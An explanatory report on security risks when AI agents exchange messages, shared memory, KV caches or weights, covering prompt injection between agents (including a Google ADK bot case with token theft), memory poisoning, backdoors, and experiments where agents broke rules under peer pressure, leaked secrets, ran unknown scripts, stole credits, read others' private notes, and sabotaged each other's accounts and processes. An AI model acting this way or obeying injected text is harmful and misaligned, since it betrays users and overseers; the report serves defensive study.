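# Security risks when AI models read or write other models' states

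## What does it mean for one model to read or write another's state?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it use tools such as a browser or a command line and feeding back the results so it can act on them. Many AI products now split tasks among several agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) defines such multi-agent systems as autonomous agents that hold delegated authority over tools, share persistent memory and coordinate by communicating.

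A model's state is everything that determines its next output: its learned weights, the text it is working from, and the intermediate values it has computed so far. One model writes another's state when it changes any of these, and reads it when it obtains a copy of them or learns something from them. An ordinary message between agents is therefore a write, and so is an edit to a model's weights. Anyone can read the message, and it may be gone in an hour, but the edit lasts until somebody undoes it, and a person would learn very little from looking at the weights.

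Researchers have studied attacks through messages and shared files for several years. But most of the evidence on caches and weights comes from 2026 preprints, some only weeks old, on small open models (models that anyone can download and run).

### A coding assistant and its subagent

*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that illustrates most of the problem. A user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, and the bug report links to a web page. The assistant's main agent, called the coordinator, runs on a large model whose developers have hardened it against malicious pages. To save money, the coordinator delegates reading the page to a second agent, called the subagent, which runs on a cheaper model.

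Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, already works like this with text. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary. A custom subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it unless the developer chooses a different one. The documentation lists lower cost as one reason to do so.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests arrive from a component that may be hostile or compromised. The web page's text crosses one when it enters the subagent, because a stranger wrote the page. The subagent's result crosses another when it returns to the coordinator. A prompt injection occurs when the page contains planted instructions and a model follows them as if they came from its user.

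### The parts another model can reach

The context is the text a model works from during one request, including standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the output of tools. A model keeps no separate record of the conversation, so the software sends the whole history again with each new request. Anything in the subagent's summary therefore stays in the coordinator's context for the rest of the session, unless the software trims it.

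Stored memory consists of notes, files and databases that outlast a session and from which software loads text into later contexts. Claude Code loads project instruction files into most subagents when they start, and each subagent is defined in a text file that a team can share through version control. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code usually detects an edit to a definition file within seconds and uses the new version the next time it delegates to that subagent. An agent that can write to the folder containing these definitions can therefore write part of the context of a subagent that has not started yet.

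A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and a saved set of them is called a checkpoint. The weights are the same for every user and every conversation. Developers often change a model by attaching an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original weights in place. Adapters are commonly of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A change to the weights or an adapter can introduce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Another model can influence the weights indirectly by writing the data on which developers train them. For instance, DeepSeek trained a series of smaller models on text from its larger R1 model. A model can also change weights directly through weight-space programming, in which one language model, called the editor model, changes another network's weights without the usual training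 by small corrective steps.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. Most last only a fraction of a second, but researchers can record them before they disappear. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A model keeps some of its intermediate results, called the KV cache, because it uses them again for every later token.

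### Prefill and decoding

Nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives: stacks of layers that pass a list of numbers for each token upward from one layer to the next. In an attention layer, each token gets three vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. The French trade publication LeMagIT gives a serviceable gloss in *IA : optimiser le cache, l'obsession de tout un secteur*: the key represents what a token is, and the value encodes the information it can contribute. The layer compares the query of the token at position i with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

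share(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

output(i) = Σⱼ≤ᵢ share(i, j) · vⱼ

Here d is the length of the vectors. No token attends to tokens that come after it, so the key and value at position j stay the same however much text follows. The software therefore computes them once and stores them. The KV cache is the stored keys and values from all layers.

A request runs in two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and fills the cache. It then produces the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. For each new token, it computes one query, compares it with every stored key, mixes the stored values, chooses the next token and appends the new key and value to the cache. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov explain in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* that operators like to separate the phases because processor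 speed usually limits prefill, while memory limits decoding.

Decoding never goes back to the text of the prompt. This matters for security because if a log records one prompt while the cache holds the keys and values of another, the model bases its answer on the cache.

Serving systems also move and reuse caches. Cloudflare runs prefill and decoding on separate servers and sends the cache from one to the other. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, can move caches that no longer fit on the accelerator chip into ordinary memory, storage or remote machines, and several servers can then share them. NVIDIA, which makes a competing serving system, reports that after the first call of a Claude Code session, 85 to 97 per cent of what later calls to the same server need is already in the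 cache, and that the system reads nearly twelve tokens from cache for each one it writes. A corrupted entry would affect every later call that reused it.

In all these deployments, the model that made a cache is also the one that uses it. In a latent handoff, one model passes a KV cache or activations to another model instead of text. The source model computes the cache and the target model answers from it. Two models rarely lay out or use their keys and values in the same way, so a learned function called a mapper converts the source's cache into a form the target can use. In the coding example, the subagent would return its cache of the web page instead of a summary, and the coordinator would write the fix without processing the page itself.

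Sharing state directly is attractive because it is faster than exchanging text and may also give better answers. With text, the sender has to write tokens and the receiver has to prefill them. *Cache-to-Cache* (Wang, 2025) reports answers about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate than with text exchange, at two and a half times the speed. *Swarm Telepathy* (Gutfreund, 2026) reports a mean gain in accuracy of 40 per cent and a fourfold gain in speed when the method is combined with cache compression. Both sets of figures are the developers' own.

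### The channels side by side

| Channel | What another model reads or writes | How long a change lasts | Can a person inspect it? | A system that uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | Text in the receiver's context | Until the session ends or the software trims the context | Yes | Claude Code subagents |
| Stored memory and shared files | Text that software loads into later contexts | Until someone edits or deletes it | Yes, if someone opens the file | Claude Code instruction and subagent files |
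| KV cache, same model | Keys and values from earlier processing | From one request to as long as storage keeps the cache | Not as text | Cloudflare's separate prefill and decoding servers |
| KV cache, different models | Keys and values that a mapper has converted | As long as the target keeps answering from that cache | Not as text | Cache-to-Cache (research) |
| Activations | Intermediate numbers inside a running model | One processing step, though effects can persist in the cache and the output | Only with special tools | Activation oracles (research) |
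| Adapters | A small set of added weights | As long as the operator keeps the adapter loaded | The numbers, but hardly their effect | vLLM, which can serve adapters on top of a base model |
| Weights, directly | The model's own learned numbers | Until someone restores an older checkpoint | The numbers, but hardly their effect | Weight-space programming (research) |
| Training data | Examples from which training computes new weights | As long as the resulting weights stay in use | Yes in principle, though there may be far too much to read | DeepSeek's smaller models trained on R1's output |

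Messages, shared files, adapters and training on another model's output are all in common use. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two common standards for messages: the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic proposed in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which Google proposed in April 2025. The Model Context Protocol's software package had over three million downloads a week when the survey was written.

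Cross-model caches appear to be used mainly in research. They require access to a model's internals, which the operators of closed models do not give to outsiders. TechRadar's *New AI-to-AI technique replaces human 'bottleneck' with an AI 'modem'* points out that nobody outside those companies knows whether they use something similar in-house. Baser and colleagues write that hosted services with mapped caches are starting to appear, citing a single company's post from November 2026. That is thin evidence of adoption, but it suggests that the caches may not remain mainly a research tool for long. Direct weight editing by a language model seems further from everyday use.

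### How large a cache is, and why nobody can read it

For a standard transformer the size of the cache follows from the architecture:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 counts one key and one value. A KV head is one set of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each vector. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that turns up in several of the experiments on caches, has 36 layers and 8 KV heads according to the model card from Qwen, the group at Alibaba that built it. Its head dimension is 128, and each number normally takes 2 bytes:

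2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kB per token

A token of English text takes about four bytes, so the cache is about 37,000 times larger than the text it represents. It would be four times larger again if each query head had its own keys and values, but in Qwen groups of four query heads share one set. At the model's native limit of 32,768 tokens, the cache takes up 4.8 GB, compared with about 8 GB for the weights at the same precision.

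The formula agrees with cache sizes measured in practice. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) built a system in which specialist agents on Qwen3-4B pass their full caches to a coordinator. They measured about 279 MB of cache per question, which corresponds to roughly 1,900 tokens. As text, those tokens would fit into 8 kB.

People can't read a cache the way they search other large files, because no single number in it stands for a word. Beyond the lowest layer, each key and value blends information from many earlier tokens, in a code that came from training rather than human design. Brito and Baquero had their specialists send a short visible statement with each cache, and a checking agent read the statements. An attacker could alter the cache and leave a plausible statement in place, and the checking agent could not detect the change.

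A cache that a person cannot read may still expose the original text to a program. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Rasymas, 2026) tested whether a target model could find exact details in a long text through a converted cache. At first it nearly always failed, with a recall of 0.09. Recall rose to 0.99 on texts of up to 32,000 tokens after software recovered the original tokens from the source model's lowest cached layer.

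Rasymas's work also shows that the formula doesn't fit every model. Several of the strongest open models no longer store plain keys and values in every layer. Some store a compressed version, and some have layers that keep a state of fixed size however long the text grows. The formula gives too high a figure for these models, sometimes by a wide margin. What they store is still no easier for a person to read.

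### What an attacker wants, and where the attacker stands

Security engineers classify harms by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means only authorised parties can learn the data. Integrity means nobody can change data or behaviour without authorisation. Availability means the system keeps working for the people entitled to use it. In the coding example, an attacker violates confidentiality by recovering the company's source code from a cache, integrity by getting the coordinator to add a security hole to the patch, and availability by garbling the cache until the coordinator produces nonsense. Most of the experiments concern integrity, and they usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the behaviour they want.

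An attacker can compromise an endpoint or tamper with data on its path to the receiver. Brito and Baquero draw this distinction for caches, and it applies equally to messages and weights. A compromised endpoint is an agent or server that the attacker controls and that produces harmful content itself. For example, the developer of the coding assistant might download a tampered checkpoint from a public repository and run the subagent on it. On-path tampering means changing an honest sender's data after the sender has produced it and before the receiver uses it. For example, someone with access to the network, or to the storage where its cache is stored, might alter the numbers produced by a sound subagent. *KVMARK* (2026), which proposes marking caches so that changes can be detected, uses the older term "man-in-the-middle" for this position.

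Attackers also differ in how much they know. Baser and colleagues test attackers who can only type requests and read the answers, and attackers who have the weights of the source model, the mapper and the target model and can compute which input will do the most damage. A high success rate for an attacker with all the weights describes a worst case, and the same rate would be far more alarming if the attacker could only edit a web page.

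The attacker's position determines which defences can work. Suppose the subagent attaches a cryptographic tag, computed from the data and a secret key, to everything it sends. If someone changes the data on the way, the tag no longer matches and the coordinator can reject it. This check doesn't protect against a compromised endpoint, because the endpoint holds the key and tags its own harmful output correctly. Prompt injection causes the same problem without a break-in. The author of the web page doesn't control a server or know the key, but once the subagent follows the planted instructions, it sends the coordinator a harmful summary with a valid tag.

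## How does an attack pass from one agent to another in a message?

Suppose the web page that the coding assistant's subagent reads describes the bug but also includes a claim that the fix requires a certain software package, which the attacker wrote. The subagent has no permission to install anything, so the attack would do no harm if it ended there. But the subagent's job is to report what the page contains about the fix, and in its summary it tells the coordinator to install the package. The coordinator, which does have permission, receives a short, sensible request from a component that its own software started, and it installs the package.

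The attacker's text was no longer identifiable as the attacker's when it reached the coordinator. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. The software marks which tokens came from the user and which from a tool, but the model only learned in training to treat them differently, and nothing forces it to. Once the subagent has restated the page in its own words, the coordinator can't tell which parts of the summary came from the attacker, and any odd phrasing that a filter might have caught is gone. The coordinator also receives the text from the subagent instead of the attacker, and the Russian technology site iXBT points out in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* that an agent may carry out a command from another internal agent that it would have refused from the attacker directly.

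Security engineers call a program in the coordinator's position a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 for a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write in the directory where a company kept its billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler was acting for both the company and the user, and it could not track whose authority it was using. An agent that acts on another agent's summary has the same problem, and it works from ordinary language, where one sentence can mix the wishes of several people.

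### The bots in Google's ADK repository

Google develops the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK) in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can report a problem (an issue) or propose a change (a pull request). In early June 2026, a triage agent read incoming pull requests, labelled them and commented on them. Other agents, which ran on Google's Gemini models, could do more, but they started only when someone with standing in the project requested them in a comment.

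The security company Pillar found that a stranger could get the triage agent to start the Gemini agents. In *I'll Just Call You*, Pillar researcher Dan Lisichkin (2026) traces the problem to the triage agent's account, adk-bot. This was a user account with collaborator status, not one of the restricted identities that GitHub offers for bots. Before starting a Gemini agent, the software checked only who had written the comment. A stranger could exploit this by opening a pull request with planted text in its description. If the triage agent followed the text, it posted a comment addressed to a Gemini agent. The comment passed the check, as designed, because it came from a collaborator's account. The software then started the Gemini agent with the rest of the comment as its instructions.

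Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the set-up. At first the triage agent ignored the planted comment, because it had standing instructions to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once Lisichkin presented the comment as a step the guidelines required. So telling an agent to stick to a procedure is weak protection when the attacker can read the procedure and imitate it.

Lisichkin could use the Gemini agent to take the access token that GitHub had issued for the job. The token let its holder edit other people's comments and submit reviews. In a mock-up, Lisichkin used these permissions to fake a history in which a collaborator had asked for an automated review and the reviewer had approved the change. Google declined to pay a reward because a human maintainer still had to merge the change, but it credited the report and hardened the repository.

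Within days of the discovery, Google had added another pair of agents with the same weakness and more power. One analysed new issues and commented through adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a collaborator asked. Google had limited the fixing agent to two command-line programs, but one of those can start other programs, and Google had not limited which files the agent could write. Lisichkin's proof of concept used a public issue to get the bot's long-lived access token sent to an outside server. The same environment also contained a Google API key and a cloud credential.

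Google deleted three of the repository's workflows in a patch dated 9 June, four days after Lisichkin reported this chain. It later judged the impact smaller than it first appeared, because changes in the public repository must pass an internal import and review step before they reach Google's own codebase. It also confirmed that the cloud credential gave access to Vertex AI, its service for running models, within a project dedicated to managing GitHub.

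The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) is more cautious than Pillar about how far an attacker could have got. The flaw was in the repository's automation, and developers who installed the ADK package did not receive it. Public records don't show whether the bot's token could change the main branch. The researchers carried out the attacks themselves, so the attacks are not evidence that anyone else exploited the flaw, although Lisichkin found that other people had already got the triage agent to post planted text. Lisichkin's report calls the case the first practical example of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Lisichkin's abstract for a poster with the same title at DEF CON, a hacker conference, claims only that it is one of the first documented examples, which seems safer.

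### Protocol pivoting

In the ADK repository, both agents belonged to one project and communicated through GitHub comments. Companies also connect agents through general standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for tools and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol for delegating tasks. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, tested systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. All six acknowledged MCP-related flaws in the five months before October 2026, according to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* on the French developers' site Developpez.

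Mohiuddin calls the pattern protocol pivoting. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, defines it as an attack in which the attacker gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and reaches something that only another protocol gives access to. For example, an application hands an agent a task over MCP, and the agent passes a planted instruction to another agent over the Agent-to-Agent Protocol. The designers of each protocol assumed that it would operate alone. When a request crosses from one protocol to the other, it often doesn't carry the record of who made it and what that person is allowed to do.

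The most serious flaw that Mohiuddin reported, with a severity of 8 out of 10, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, a program that lets agents query databases. The toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker who controlled part of a web address in a request could make the toolbox contact a machine inside the company's network that the attacker couldn't reach from outside. This kind of attack is called server-side request forgery, and it is much older than language models. It is also a clear case of the confused deputy problem, with the toolbox as the deputy. Google's fix restricts which network addresses the toolbox may contact, and the toolbox now rejects an unsafe base address at startup. The restriction doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so it works even if an attacker has fooled the model. The flaw at Rapid7 scored only 2.7, and the company fixed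 it in September.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, considers protocol pivoting a form of prompt injection rather than a new class of attack. He seems to be right about the mechanism, since hostile text gets into a model's context and the model acts on it, and the Google flaw as described needs only one agent and one tool. But calling it prompt injection draws attention to the model that read the text, and in these cases the fixes that worked were made elsewhere.

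Elad Meged of Novee Security reached a similar view after attacking coding agents in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". The vulnerabilities were in the software around the model. In one chain, that software approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they leaked secrets. Anthropic patched each hole Meged reported, but Meged kept finding others. The last attack made no connection to an outside server and left nothing in the logs. Infobae describes the same difficulty in Mohiuddin's cases, where every agent in the chain may be doing exactly what its designers intended, so no single step looks like an attack.

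### Pressure from other agents

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has had to plant an instruction. But agents also change their behaviour in response to what other agents appear to be doing, even without instructions.

*AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa, describes a test of this at the security company Check Point. The researchers put an agent on a finance team and asked it to write a report. The report required a file from a folder that the agent's instructions prohibited it from opening, so it could obey only by reporting the problem and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers wrote all the updates themselves, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They also tried to adjust the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time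 without pressure, but the actual starting rates were lower.

| What teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder | Starting rate in the same series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insisted that someone had lifted the restriction | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that the benefit outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return an earlier favour | 17% | 33% |
| One agreed with the rule, then opened the folder | 48% | 33% |
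| Four agreed with the rule, then opened the folder | 74% | 44% |
| Eight agreed with the rule, then opened the folder | 98% | 44% |

Arguing with the agent backfired. When a teammate told it that it was choosing the worse option, it replied that the rule was "categorical". But when teammates promised to obey the rule, then said they had reconsidered and opened the file, the agent usually opened it too, although they gave no reasons and made no request. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like new information, while someone who pushes for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as pressure. That's plausible, but the main series can't confirm it, because the number of teammates who changed their minds rose together with the number who had opened the folder, and either could have influenced the agent.

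The agent's explanations did not reveal the cause. In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, it never mentioned a teammate. In about 90 per cent of them it gave no explanation, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. An investigator who read only this agent's log would miss the influence, which can be detected only by comparing many runs.

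Check Point tested only one model, which Laurmaa calls a leading frontier model without naming it, in one scenario tuned to make its decision uncertain. An agent with a starting rate close to zero might hardly change. Check Point also sells a product for the problem the article describes. Still, a rise from 44 to 98 per cent over hundreds of runs is far too large to be chance, and the design rules out most other explanations because the researchers controlled every message the agent saw.

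HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports on a test closer to an actual attack, which the technology company AE Studio ran during a hackathon sponsored by the nonprofit AI Alignment Foundation. The researchers told coding agents to repair a broken pricing service and gave each one a secret token, with instructions not to share it. The agents could ask for help on a forum where 24 other agents were active. Those agents offered help with the bug, but demanded the token and asked the newcomer to run an installation script first.

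In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15 per cent of the time and ran the script 24 per cent of the time. In a control group with an ordinary help forum, they posted the token 2 per cent of the time and never ran the script. So agents seldom leak a secret merely because they have a forum to post on. The comparison could show whether 24 agents are more persuasive than one only if the ordinary forum had contained the same demands.

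In another variation, the researchers told agents that another agent would replace them if they failed, and 34 per cent ran the script, compared with 19 per cent without the threat. In 49 further runs, the instructions did not mention the forum, yet 80 per cent of the agents opened it and 59 per cent signed up. Three agents posted the token and five ran the script.

The nine models differed widely, so the averages depend on which models were tested. Most of the leaked tokens came from open models by DeepSeek and Z.ai. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 consecutive trials. With that many trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, which is well below the average. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 have no complete score because their providers' content filters cut the trials short.

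Direct requests reduced violations in Check Point's test but succeeded fairly often in AE Studio's. This may be partly because AE Studio's forum offered the agent something it needed for its task, whereas Check Point's teammates had only arguments and a past favour to appeal to. The choice of models may explain more of the difference, since Check Point used a single frontier model and AE Studio's leaks came mostly from cheaper open ones. Only a test of both kinds of pressure on the same models would show which matters more.

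### When a second agent helps the attacker

In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed that a malicious prompt could spread through a group of agents like a computer virus by instructing each agent to copy it into its own messages, even when the agents didn't share all their communications. They proposed labelling messages that came from other agents rather than the user, but found that the labels worked well only alongside other safeguards. Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten language models in three arrangements of agents using *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, and found the systems highly vulnerable.

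Neither result means that every added agent makes a system less safe. Suppose a privileged agent, reading the attacker's text directly, would follow it with probability q. Now put another agent in front of it to read the text. The attack must succeed twice: the reading agent has to pass the instruction on (probability a), and the privileged agent has to carry out a request that comes from the reading agent (probability b). The second agent helps the attacker only if

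a × b > q

If q is 10 per cent and the reading agent passes on half of all planted instructions (a = 0.5), the attacker gains from the extra agent when the privileged agent carries out more than 20 per cent of the requests it receives that way (b > 0.2). These numbers are invented, but the inequality shows why an extra agent can either help or hinder the attacker. The value of a is small when the reading agent returns only a short answer in a fixed format. The value of b is large, possibly close to 1, when the privileged agent treats every internal message as a legitimate task.

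In the ADK repository, q was zero for an outsider because an outsider's comment could not start the privileged agent. Any chance of success through the triage agent was therefore a gain for the attacker. An extra agent probably amplifies an attack most clearly when it accepts text from people whose text would not otherwise reach the privileged agent, and sends messages under an identity that the privileged agent's gate accepts.

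The arithmetic is different when many agents read the same hostile content and the attacker needs only one of them to comply. If each complies with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At AE Studio's average leak rate of 15 per cent for the token, the chance that at least one of ten agents holding the same secret would leak it is about 80 per cent. This assumes that the agents act independently, which real agents do not, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Ten copies of GPT-6.1-Sol might all refuse. But Check Point's results suggest that each agent that breaks a rule in public makes the next one more likely to break it too. In a follow-up, Check Point replaced the scripted messages with messages from agents that had really broken the rule, and these were just as influential. This is one condition for a chain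 reaction, but the main experiment had only one live agent, so it did not measure how far a chain reaction would spread in a group.

An agent that checks another agent's work may not stop the attack either. If both run on the same model, a text that misleads one has a good chance of misleading the other, and a reviewing agent that sees only a summary has even less information than the agent that read the page. In the first chain of the ADK case, the remaining obstacle was a person who had to merge the change. In the Google toolbox, it is now a fixed list of permitted addresses. An attacker can't change that list through a message, and has to deceive the person some other way, as Lisichkin tried to do with a faked review history.

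Research on these later steps is sparse. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. About two thirds dealt with hostile input, such as prompt injection and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Only four (4.7 per cent) dealt mainly with what happens when an agent acts, such as misuse of tools, injected code and escapes from a restricted environment. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by nearly four to one.

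An extra agent may be more useful for detecting a breach than for preventing one. Of 43 agents that had shared the token in AE Studio's experiments, only 8 disclosed it unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when the researchers asked. Of 117 that had run the script, 15 disclosed it unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals are too large for the 181 trials alone, so they presumably include runs from the other variations. A supervising agent that asked after every task would have caught nearly all of these cases, but only after the token was on the forum. To learn why an agent had done it, the supervisor would also need a record of every message the agent had read, in order, because the agent in Check Point's test never named its teammates as a reason.

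## What happens when agents write to the same memory and files?

Suppose the coding assistant's subagent saves a note in the project's memory that builds need the malicious package, but never mentions the package to the coordinator. Two weeks later, another developer asks a different agent to set up a test server. That agent loads the project's notes, finds the subagent's note and installs the package, even though the two agents never exchanged a message. By then, the subagent's work finished long ago, and the web page it read may be offline.

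Memory software stores a record during or after a session, retrieves the records that seem relevant when a new task arrives, and inserts them into the model's context. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes several kinds of record, including graphs of connected facts, linked notes, and short facts that software extracts from conversations and stores with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. The software computes one for the new task, t, compares it with the embedding m of each record, and fetches the closest matches, often by this measure:

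similarity(t, m) = t·m / (|t| |m|)

The score depends on the topic of a record and takes no account of who wrote it or whether it is true. A planted note about installing packages will therefore tend to come up when someone is installing packages. For the attack to work on a given task, three things have to happen:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(followed, if retrieved)

A malicious record in shared memory can influence an agent on every task that resembles it, whereas a malicious message can usually do so only once, when it arrives. Even if the record is unlikely to work on any one task, it can become likely to work at least once over many tasks.

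The record's origin also tends to disappear. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, one agent processes poisoned input in the first week and saves it to shared session memory, where an agent with a different job later retrieves it. The user interface merges each agent's additions into a single timeline, so even a user who reviews the history may not spot the attack. The later agent has little reason to doubt what it finds. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes one agent as saying, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." That agent was in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents on several companies' models work side by side.

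### Getting an entry into the store

An attacker may not need direct access to an agent's memory to corrupt it. Some agents serve many users and save past requests and the reasoning used to answer them as examples for later requests. In MINJA, an attack published in 2025, the attacker is an ordinary user who only sends requests, and the agent itself saves the harmful records. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), MINJA's developers claim that more than 95 per cent of injections succeeded and that the attack success rate exceeded 70 per cent on most datasets. Filters failed because the requests looked harmless. A request to consult a different database entry, for example, can be legitimate. According to the same paper, the tests largely used idealised or controlled settings, so the rates may be lower in a busy system.

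An attacker with direct write access controls an agent or account that is allowed to write to the store, so P(stored) is close to 1. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) suggests watching for an unusual number of writes and for entries that contradict established facts. According to the paper, the hardest case is an agent that behaves well for a long time before writing false entries.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents, which did 91 to 97 per cent of tasks correctly with clean memory. With poisoned memory and no defence, 55 to 67 per cent of their responses shifted towards the attacker's target. The experiments injected entries in more than one way, so these figures do not isolate the effect of direct write access. MINJA used different agents and tasks, so comparing its 70 per cent with these figures does not show which route is more dangerous.

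Some of *MemPoison*'s attacks split the harmful content across several plausible records, and these often failed because the software did not retrieve all the pieces together. If an attack needs three records and the software independently retrieves each with a probability of 80 per cent, it retrieves all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An attacker may still split the content, because a filter that checks records one at a time can find nothing wrong with any of them.

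### Files that agents treat as instructions

Shared documents and code repositories also work as memory, even when nobody set them up as such. An agent fixing a bug reads the surrounding code, the comments and perhaps the change history, all of which other agents may have written. An instruction file is even more useful to an attacker, because software loads it for every task and the model has learned to treat its contents as standing instructions.

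In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break live agents that had persistent memory and could communicate by email and Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that automatically started a session for each agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist in a file. A slide summary of the paper reports that people who did not own the agents exploited this to create background processes with no stopping condition. Each session also began with a fresh context, which would not have included the conversation that led to a checklist entry.

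### Eight simulated towns

Emergence AI, a New York company that develops agents, ran an experiment long enough to see stored content return. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes the design. On 29 June 2026, the researchers started eight simulated towns from the same state, with ten agents in each. The agents had more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, voting, running code and sending money. They needed credits to buy energy, and the simulation permanently deleted any agent that stayed at zero for 24 hours. In seven towns all the agents ran on one model, and the eighth had a mix of models.

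Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, according to Inc. Russia. The Grok 4.3 town died out on the fourth day, after all its agents ran out of energy. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* reports that none of the eight towns resisted all three of the researchers' attacks, though only seven survived long enough to face them.

The first attack began on day four. Two waves of messages linked to a page that promised free credits and offered code to run, and a third wave included the code in the messages themselves. Agents in all seven towns recognised the attack and warned the others. In the town running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one agent nevertheless used code from the page to raise its own balance in the town's database. The town's money ended up in accounts the attacker had specified. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attacker's code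 in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

No town cleaned up after the campaign ended. About 46 hours later, an agent in the Gemini town found the malicious address in an old message and tried to open it again. The page was already offline, so the attempt did no harm. A test that ended with the attack would have missed this attempt, and so would a defence that inspected only the agents' notes, because the address was in their stored mail.

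On day ten, a forged memo from the town hall claimed that human lawmakers were planning to shut down leading AI systems, including the towns. No town checked the claim before acting on it, and the Gemini town amended its constitution within 78 minutes. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes. Over the next five days, the town's agents still cited the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the correction. Adding a true entry to a memory doesn't remove the false one, and software may retrieve either.

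The last attack, on day 13, was a search tool that gave access to every agent's private diaries and notes. The researchers said openly that the tool came from a break-in. Nine agents in the Gemini town ran 185 searches, and one agent ran 140 of them. Agents in the GPT-5.5 town ran 11 searches, all to find out what had leaked about themselves, and none read another agent's notes.

Each model had only one town to itself, so the differences between models could be due to chance. The threat of deletion also made free credits unusually tempting. There is better evidence that agents can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it, because this happened in several towns. Emergence AI concludes that the software around an agent should block dangerous actions rather than leave them to the agent's judgement. The company sells services built on that idea, although Qubit notes that the data are public.

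### Three agents with incompatible instructions

A shared workspace can go wrong even without an attacker. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one Python program on a shared machine, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The team did 120 runs with each model and watched each run for four hours.

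Each of the three agents was following a legitimate instruction, but the other two looked much like intruders to it, and it quickly assumed they were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the other agents' processes, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

How the runs ended depended on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out by force or did not end, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a way to stop. In many truces, the agents apologised in files or in notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

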